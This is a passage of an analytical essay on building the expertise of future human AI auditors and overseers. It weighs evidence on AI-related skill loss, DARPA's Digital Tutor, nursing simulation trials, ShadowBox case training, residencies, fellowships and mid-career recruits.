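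The two studies may both be right. In Poland the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent, with a plausible range of 11 to 47 per cent. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range runs from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent. A true fall of 11 to 24 per cent would fit both, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that doctors search less carefully while they regularly use AI and recover once they stop. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI marked growths for them.

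The equivalent for a senior auditor would be reading a ledger less closely because she is used to software flagging the odd entries. If her skill comes back after a few months without the software, her employer could protect it by having her do some files unaided, but it hardly matters that the loss is temporary if she never works that way.

Two smaller bodies of evidence are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and those who already found the most adenomas kept improving. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six Polish doctors, in which those who had trained with AI had better results in later examinations. Six people are too few to separate the effect of the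 training from ordinary differences in talent. The doctors in all of this research also kept practising, because they still handled the instrument and looked at the screen, whereas a trainee auditor would get no practice if her software sent unusual entries straight to her manager.

### From an hour to a career

The learning experiments lasted from 15 minutes to a few classroom sessions, and any final test came within about a week. The workplace and medical studies cover months or a few years, but they mostly measure how fast people finish a chat or how often they find a growth. It is reasonable to conclude that people who let AI do the thinking usually learn less from the task, but it is unknown how large that loss would be after thirteen years.

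The loss in learning could grow over time, because a trainee who did not understand her first year's files has less to build on in her second. It could also shrink, because an auditor sees the same kinds of error many times and may eventually learn what she skipped at first. Better AI could make the loss larger than these experiments suggest. The programmers used GPT-4o, which they had to ask for help, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use tools that do the work with less prompting.

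The experiments give reason to doubt Catrinescu's assumption that people learn nothing from work they do with AI. The programmers who asked for explanations and the students who used the hint version did about as well as people without AI. Suppose half of all juniors use AI like that and learn as much as they would unaided, while the other half learn nothing from the 57 per cent of their work that they delegate. In Catrinescu's formula, the first group's skill would settle at 0.73, the level without AI, and the second group's at 0.35, for an average of 0.54.

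A profession like that could still produce good overseers, though perhaps only half as many, if it promoted the juniors who had learned the skill. Firms would struggle to identify them from finished work alone. Juniors may have a better idea of how much they have learned, since Shen and Tamkin's unaided group reported learning more than the AI group reported. But a junior who wants promotion has little reason to tell her manager that she has learned nothing, so the firm would have to test her without AI.

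## Trials of other ways to build expertise

An employer that finds its juniors cannot do the work without AI could send them on an intensive course, set them simulated cases or pay senior staff to teach them. It could also recruit people who developed their judgement in another profession. If any of these can replace years of junior work, cutting junior hiring now need not cause a shortage of overseers in the 2040s.

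### Sixteen weeks against nine years

The US defence research agency DARPA built the Digital Tutor, a computer program that teaches new Navy recruits to run and repair the Navy's computer networks. The 16-week course aimed to give them the skill of someone with years of experience. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) reports an independent evaluation of the Tutor by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

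In spring 2012 the institute compared 12 graduates of the tutor with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience. Commanders had picked the experienced technicians as especially capable. Teams of three spent two and a half days on faults drawn from 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent ashore when their own technicians could not fix a problem. The teams also did a half-day security exercise, and each person took a written test and faced a panel of senior technicians.

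| Test | Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom, 35 weeks | Experienced, 9.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults solved, of those attempted | 104 of 140 | 33 of 87 | 52 of 100 |
| Harmful changes left in the system, per fault attempted | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Panel's rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Written test, out of about 350 points | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

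The tutor's graduates solved twice as many faults as the experienced technicians and did less damage. Each group had only four teams, so the exact figures are uncertain, but such a large gap in faults solved is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The security exercise is the most relevant to AI oversight, because each team had to inspect a system that someone else had set up and find what was wrong with it. The experienced technicians did best. Fletcher and Morrison blame the course, because its security expert was called away just after it began and his substitutes mostly lectured. That is plausible, since the classroom graduates scored no better than the tutor's. But finding unreported violations may also take more experience than repairing a reported fault. The gap between the tutor's graduates and the experienced teams could even be due to chance, so the trial can't settle whether tutoring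 can replace experience in this kind of work.

In *An analysis of personalized learning systems for Navy training and education settings*, Robbins (2016) doubts that the tutor produced the equivalent of many years' experience, because technicians on ships often specialise and people fresh from a course are more used to tests. The experienced group's score of 132 out of 350 on the written test fits his objection. If people can do the job well for nine years and still score that low, the test probably covers much that they don't use.

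He also describes a later Navy survey of 58 working graduates of the tutor course, 59 of the traditional course, and their supervisors. The tutor course's graduates rated themselves significantly more proficient on only three of 33 critical tasks, and with that many comparisons, one or two significant differences could easily arise by chance. The Navy concluded that the tutor was at best as effective as the traditional course and cost $32,000 more per student.

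That figure leaves out the ten weeks the tutor cut from training. At the $148 a day the Navy used in 2007 to value a sailor's time, those weeks are worth about $10,000, or a third of the difference. Fletcher and Morrison reach the opposite conclusion, that the classroom route costs 62 per cent more per learner, or about $180,000, but only because they add the years of learning at work that its graduates would need to catch up. If the survey is right and there was little to catch up on, most of that saving disappears.

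A survey of opinions is weaker evidence of skill than a test of whether someone can repair a fault, but only the survey covered people in their jobs. The safest conclusion is that 16 weeks of very good teaching can make people better than many experienced staff at solving well-defined technical problems, but that the advantage may be hard to see once they are at work.

### The experts inside the tutor

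DARPA could not have built the software tutor without experts. It auditioned specialists by having each teach a student for half an hour, and chose 24 as human tutors. They taught 15 sailors, mostly one to one, for 15 weeks while DARPA recorded every conversation. Finding the human tutors and running this course took about half the budget. An author, usually one of the human tutors, then worked with an engineer to turn the recordings into software.

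The finished program sets a problem on a working network, monitors what the trainee does and prompts her to explain why it worked or failed. It rarely gives her the answer. When the conversation goes beyond what the software can handle, it calls a human instructor. Trainees who finish a topic early get harder problems instead of moving on, so everybody completes the course at the same time.

A profession therefore needs experts to create such a course but relatively few to run it. The Navy qualifies about 2,000 of these technicians a year, so 24 people's teaching could in principle reach thousands. In the agencies' earlier staffing crises, each senior could teach only a few trainees at a time. A small generation of AI overseers might be able to train a large one, as long as somebody records their teaching before they retire.

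AI oversight has nothing like the other ingredient, the archive of 20,000 real faults with solutions that specialists could agree on. A course on judging a developer's safety case would have to start with perhaps a few dozen cases, many still in dispute. It would also need frequent revision as AI systems change.

Others also can't simply copy the Navy's program. DARPA spent about $35.5 million on it, and Matuschak complains in *DARPA Digital Tutor* that the published descriptions have too little detail to build on. Fletcher describes a 2017 workshop, co-hosted by the institute that had evaluated the Navy's tutor, where participants agreed that digital tutors were ready for wider and more routine use.

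Sherlock, an older training program for US Air Force electronics technicians, provides more direct evidence on rare failures. Fletcher and Morrison report that 20 to 25 hours of the training improved performance on difficult and rare faults about as much as four years at work. This makes sense, because technicians at work have to wait for rare faults that a program can present every hour.

The same would be true of AI auditing. In the earlier example, where one system in 200 has a serious hidden fault and an auditor reviews 15 systems a year, she would need 400 years to see 30 such faults. A course could show her 30 in a few weeks. The course would also need to include plenty of sound systems, or she would learn to expect a fault in every file and might lose patience at work, where faults are rare.

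### Simulated patients in place of real ones

Nursing schools began to replace hospital practice with simulation because there were too few places to practise, a shortage that junior auditors would recognise. *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned new students at ten American nursing programmes to three groups. One group had ordinary clinical training, with no more than 10 per cent of the hours in simulation. In the other two, simulation replaced 25 or 50 per cent of clinical hours. In the simulations, students worked on realistic patient situations, often with computerised manikins. The trial ran from autumn 2011 until the students graduated in May 2013.

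Among the 666 students who completed the study, the three groups did not differ significantly in nursing knowledge, in clinical competence as rated by instructors, or in pass rates for the national licensing examination. In the graduates' first jobs, managers' ratings of their competence and readiness for practice also did not differ significantly between the groups at six weeks, three months or six months.

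If an hour of simulation were worth only half an hour with patients, students who replaced half their hours would have had about a quarter less practice than students who used no simulation. A study of this size would probably have detected a large loss of skill as a result, but it might have missed a small one. A manager's rating also does not measure how often a new nurse failed to notice that a patient was getting worse.

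The trial has two limits that matter for governance staff. Every student still spent at least half of their clinical hours with real patients, so Hayden and colleagues cannot say what would happen with none. Simulation also replaced only part of a degree, and the graduates all went on to ordinary junior posts where they worked with managers and senior nurses. An audit firm could take the trial as good evidence for replacing half of a trainee's file work with simulated files, but not for abolishing the trainee's job.

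Realistic simulations are also easier to design for nursing than for AI governance. Nursing teachers know what a failing heart looks like and can program a manikin accordingly, but nobody yet knows how AI systems will typically fail in 2043.

### Learning from experts' ranked decisions

Where there is no agreed right answer, trainees can compare their reasoning with that of experts. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, developed a method for this called ShadowBox. ShadowBox's *SBox User Guide* (2021) describes a realistic scenario that stops at several points for the trainee to make a decision. She typically ranks a few options and writes down her reasons. She then sees how a small panel of experts ranked them, and why. Where the experts could not agree, she also sees a minority view. Finally, she writes down the main thing she learned.

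An exercise for AI overseers could start from a recruitment tool at Amazon. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had been building software to rate job applicants, trained on ten years of past applications, most of them from men. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected it for particular terms, but it could still have favoured men in other ways. Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

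In the exercise, the company has a different name and the trainee is its compliance officer. She reads a one-page description of the data and a note from the engineers, who found two terms that lowered women's scores and removed their effect. When they repeated the test, the terms no longer made a difference. They want her to approve the software by Friday so recruiters can use it. She ranks four options from best to worst. The rankings here are invented for illustration.

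| Option | Trainee's rank | Panel's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Approve it, because the engineers have fixed the fault | 3 | 4 |
| Approve it and check every month how many women it recommends | 1 | 3 |
| Delay it and test pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex | 2 | 1 |
| End the project | 4 | 2 |

She wrote that monthly checks would catch any remaining problem without holding up the recruiters. According to the feedback, the panel noticed from the engineers' note that the repeated test covered only the two terms they already knew about. The software had learned to prefer men from data on ten years of hiring. That history is still in the data, so the software can find the same pattern in sports, job titles or the verbs people use to describe their work. Monthly checks would reveal this only after the company had rejected applicants, and for a post that attracts six women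 a month, it could take a year to collect enough data to detect the bias.

One expert would have ended the project at once, arguing that nobody can list every sign of a person's sex. The trainee reads that view too, and then learns what happened at Amazon. She writes that she checked whether the fault was fixed but didn't ask where it came from. A week later she gets a file about lending software whose developers have removed customers' postcodes but kept the names of the shops each customer uses. If she asks what else could reveal where a customer lives, she has learned a lesson that applies beyond CVs.

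This kind of training needs little expert time. If five experts spend three hours each on a case, a library of 100 cases takes 1,500 hours, which is less than one person's working year. The training depends on having the right experts. If the panel shares a blind spot, a trainee's growing agreement with it is a poor measure of success. Using real incidents helps, because the organisers can check rankings the experts made before they knew the outcome against what later came to light. ShadowBox sells the training, so its guide is more reliable on the method's procedure than on its effectiveness.

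### AI tutors and the gap between a course and a job

The Navy's engineers had to program their tutor by hand. A language model can now discuss almost any subject with a trainee at very little cost, but this doesn't show that an AI tutor could do for auditors what DARPA did for technicians.

The randomised trial in Turkish high schools gives reason to doubt that assumption, because even the tutor that gave hints improved students' practice without improving their later test results. The Navy's program worked with trainees for about six hours a day, repeatedly asked them for explanations and tested them constantly. It may have succeeded more because of those methods than because the teacher was a computer.

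A tutor that raises test scores may not produce good judgement at work. After seven weeks with the Navy's tutor, differences in trainees' written test scores accounted for only about 41 per cent of the differences in how well they repaired faults, even though the faults in that job have known solutions. In an earlier trial, trainees with only four weeks of tutoring outscored their own Navy instructors on a written test, by 126 points to 96. Fletcher and Morrison still considered the instructors essential, partly because the instructors introduced recruits to how the Navy works.

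A tutor could teach an AI overseer which documents a safety case should contain. She would find it harder to learn from a tutor how to notice that a product manager who usually answers within the hour has taken nine days over one question, or how to tell a director that the launch has to wait. A good trial would give an AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of new compliance staff for six months. A year later, it would compare how many planted faults each half found in unfamiliar files without AI.

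### Residencies and who would pay for them

A funded junior post keeps trainees in a real workplace but makes training the purpose of the job. Brookings proposes residencies for white-collar professions, modelled on how hospitals train doctors. Medical residents treat real patients under supervision from the start, senior doctors explain their reasoning, and the residents gradually gain independence. A law resident would shadow negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and then lead cases, with a mentor reviewing her choices. An AI audit resident could sit in on interviews with a developer in her first month and run one in her second year.

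Brookings does not discuss the risk that a rival will poach the resident, but the common fund it proposes would solve much of that problem. If the fund repays what a firm spent on training her, the firm does not lose that money when she leaves for a rival, and the rival has already paid into the fund. Britain has a similar scheme for apprenticeships, in which large employers pay a payroll levy that they can reclaim only by spending it on approved training.

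Under a payroll levy, a firm that replaces half its staff with software would pay roughly half as much. Brookings prefers to charge firms for the junior roles they automate, which solves that problem. But a new audit firm that has never employed juniors might pay nothing and recruit from other firms. A charge on all firms in proportion to revenue would be harder to avoid.

The fund's rules would also have to say who counts as a trainee, or employers could reclaim their money by sending existing managers on courses. Repaying costs doesn't ensure good teaching, so the fund could hold back part of the money until the resident passes an independent test without using AI.

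By one estimate, training a bank examiner costs roughly $400,000. At that rate, 1,000 residents would cost about $400 million. Brookings suggests that foundations could pay for shared curricula and for organisations that help firms offer training they could not build alone. Otherwise, it warns, young people will pay for extra degrees and bootcamps of doubtful quality, or compete for informal internships that depend on family connections.

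Residencies can work on a large scale, as they do in medicine, but nobody has compared a white-collar residency with an ordinary junior job. Residents also need seniors with time to teach, and money alone cannot produce those seniors quickly. The proposal is therefore much more useful in 2027 than in 2043.

### Fellowships in AI policy and safety

AI governance already has fellowships that resemble residencies, funded largely by donors. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in US government offices and think tanks. MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) hosts fellows for a few months of policy research. Donors who want more people in the field don't mind which employer gets them, so the risk of poaching doesn't deter them from paying for training.

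Programmes like these cite the jobs their former fellows hold as evidence of success. Such figures are hard to interpret because the programmes choose people who were already likely to succeed. Suppose a fellowship accepts 50 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those accepted work in AI governance three years later, an apparent success rate of 80 per cent. If 30 of the 50 best rejected applicants also work in the field, the fellowship has probably added about ten people. The true number could be lower, since the rejected applicants were presumably a little weaker to begin with.

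Job titles also reveal little about judgement. Fellows may find work because the programme taught them something, because it introduced them to employers, or because its name looks good on a CV. A programme could separate its effect from that of its selection by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery, then following those admitted and those turned away for several years. It could also compare the two groups' judgement by giving them the same case files to review. With dozens of places in a class, it would have to combine results from several classes to learn much.

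Fellowships can matter a great deal in a small field, where 30 capable people may be a noticeable share of a regulator's technical staff. But they could not train enough people for every bank and hospital that has to appoint someone to oversee a high-risk system.

### People who change profession

AI governance already recruits many of its staff in mid-career, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do the work as well as people who started in the field. The Navy's tutor offers some indirect evidence, because its makers adapted it into an 18-week course for military veterans. Most of the veterans were unemployed, and few had any experience of computer networks. Fletcher and Morrison report that 97 completed the course. Six months later, all but one of those who had looked for work in information technology had found it, at a median salary of $73,000, typical for a network administrator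 with three to five years' experience.

The veterans were about 30 on average, so this was a change of career. They were also carefully chosen. Of the more than 2,400 people who registered, 837 finished the application, about 200 broadly met the criteria and 100 began the course. There was no comparison group, and a job offer reflects what an employer expects of someone more than how well she performs. Bank examiners who transferred from other departments of the FDIC qualified sooner than new recruits, which is also encouraging but hard to interpret.

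A general fall in junior hiring would leave fewer career changers to recruit, since they were juniors once too, but this is less of a problem for people from jobs that AI can't easily do. Hospitals need new nurses to care for patients, whatever happens to paperwork, so a nurse who starts in 2027 will probably have fifteen years of practice by 2042. She would know far better than most auditors whether software is sending the wrong patients home. She would need to learn how AI systems fail and how to test them, but compressed courses seem to teach that kind of technical material well. The same could work for engineers, teachers and factory inspectors.

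That route gives people knowledge of a particular domain. It helps less with learning to judge a developer's internal controls or apply an unclear rule, because the people who practise those skills every day mostly work in the professions that AI threatens.

### Which routes have the best evidence and the most room

The table ranks each route by how strong the trial evidence is that it builds working skill, and by how many people it could plausibly train for AI oversight. Both rankings involve judgement, especially the second.

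| Route | Evidence | Numbers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated practice | 1 | 4 | A large randomised trial followed nurses into work, but good cases and teachers are limited |
| Compressed training | 2 | 3 | Very large gains in a small trial, with little sign of them in a later survey; expensive to build and cheap to repeat |
| AI tutors | 3 | 1 | Almost no limit on places, but better practice did not mean better test results |
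| Lateral entry | 4 | 2 | Draws on the whole workforce, with no fair comparison of performance |
| Fellowships | 5 | 6 | Selection hides their effect, and classes are small |
| Residencies outside medicine | 6 | 5 | No trial yet, and each resident needs a senior's time |

Residencies have the least evidence behind them, but only because nobody has tried them in these professions. They most resemble the junior jobs that trained today's overseers, so they are the least likely to leave out something that nobody knew was important. AI tutors are more likely to do so. A regulator could enrol 10,000 people next month and learn years later that they can recite the rules but don't notice faults.

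A regulator could combine several routes. It could recruit a mid-career nurse, use a 16-week course to teach her how AI systems fail, give her 100 simulated cases and then pay for a year of supervised reviews. The supervised year would be the hardest part to expand, and the simulated cases would need experts who had seen real failures. Both would be easier to arrange while people who trained before generative AI are still working.
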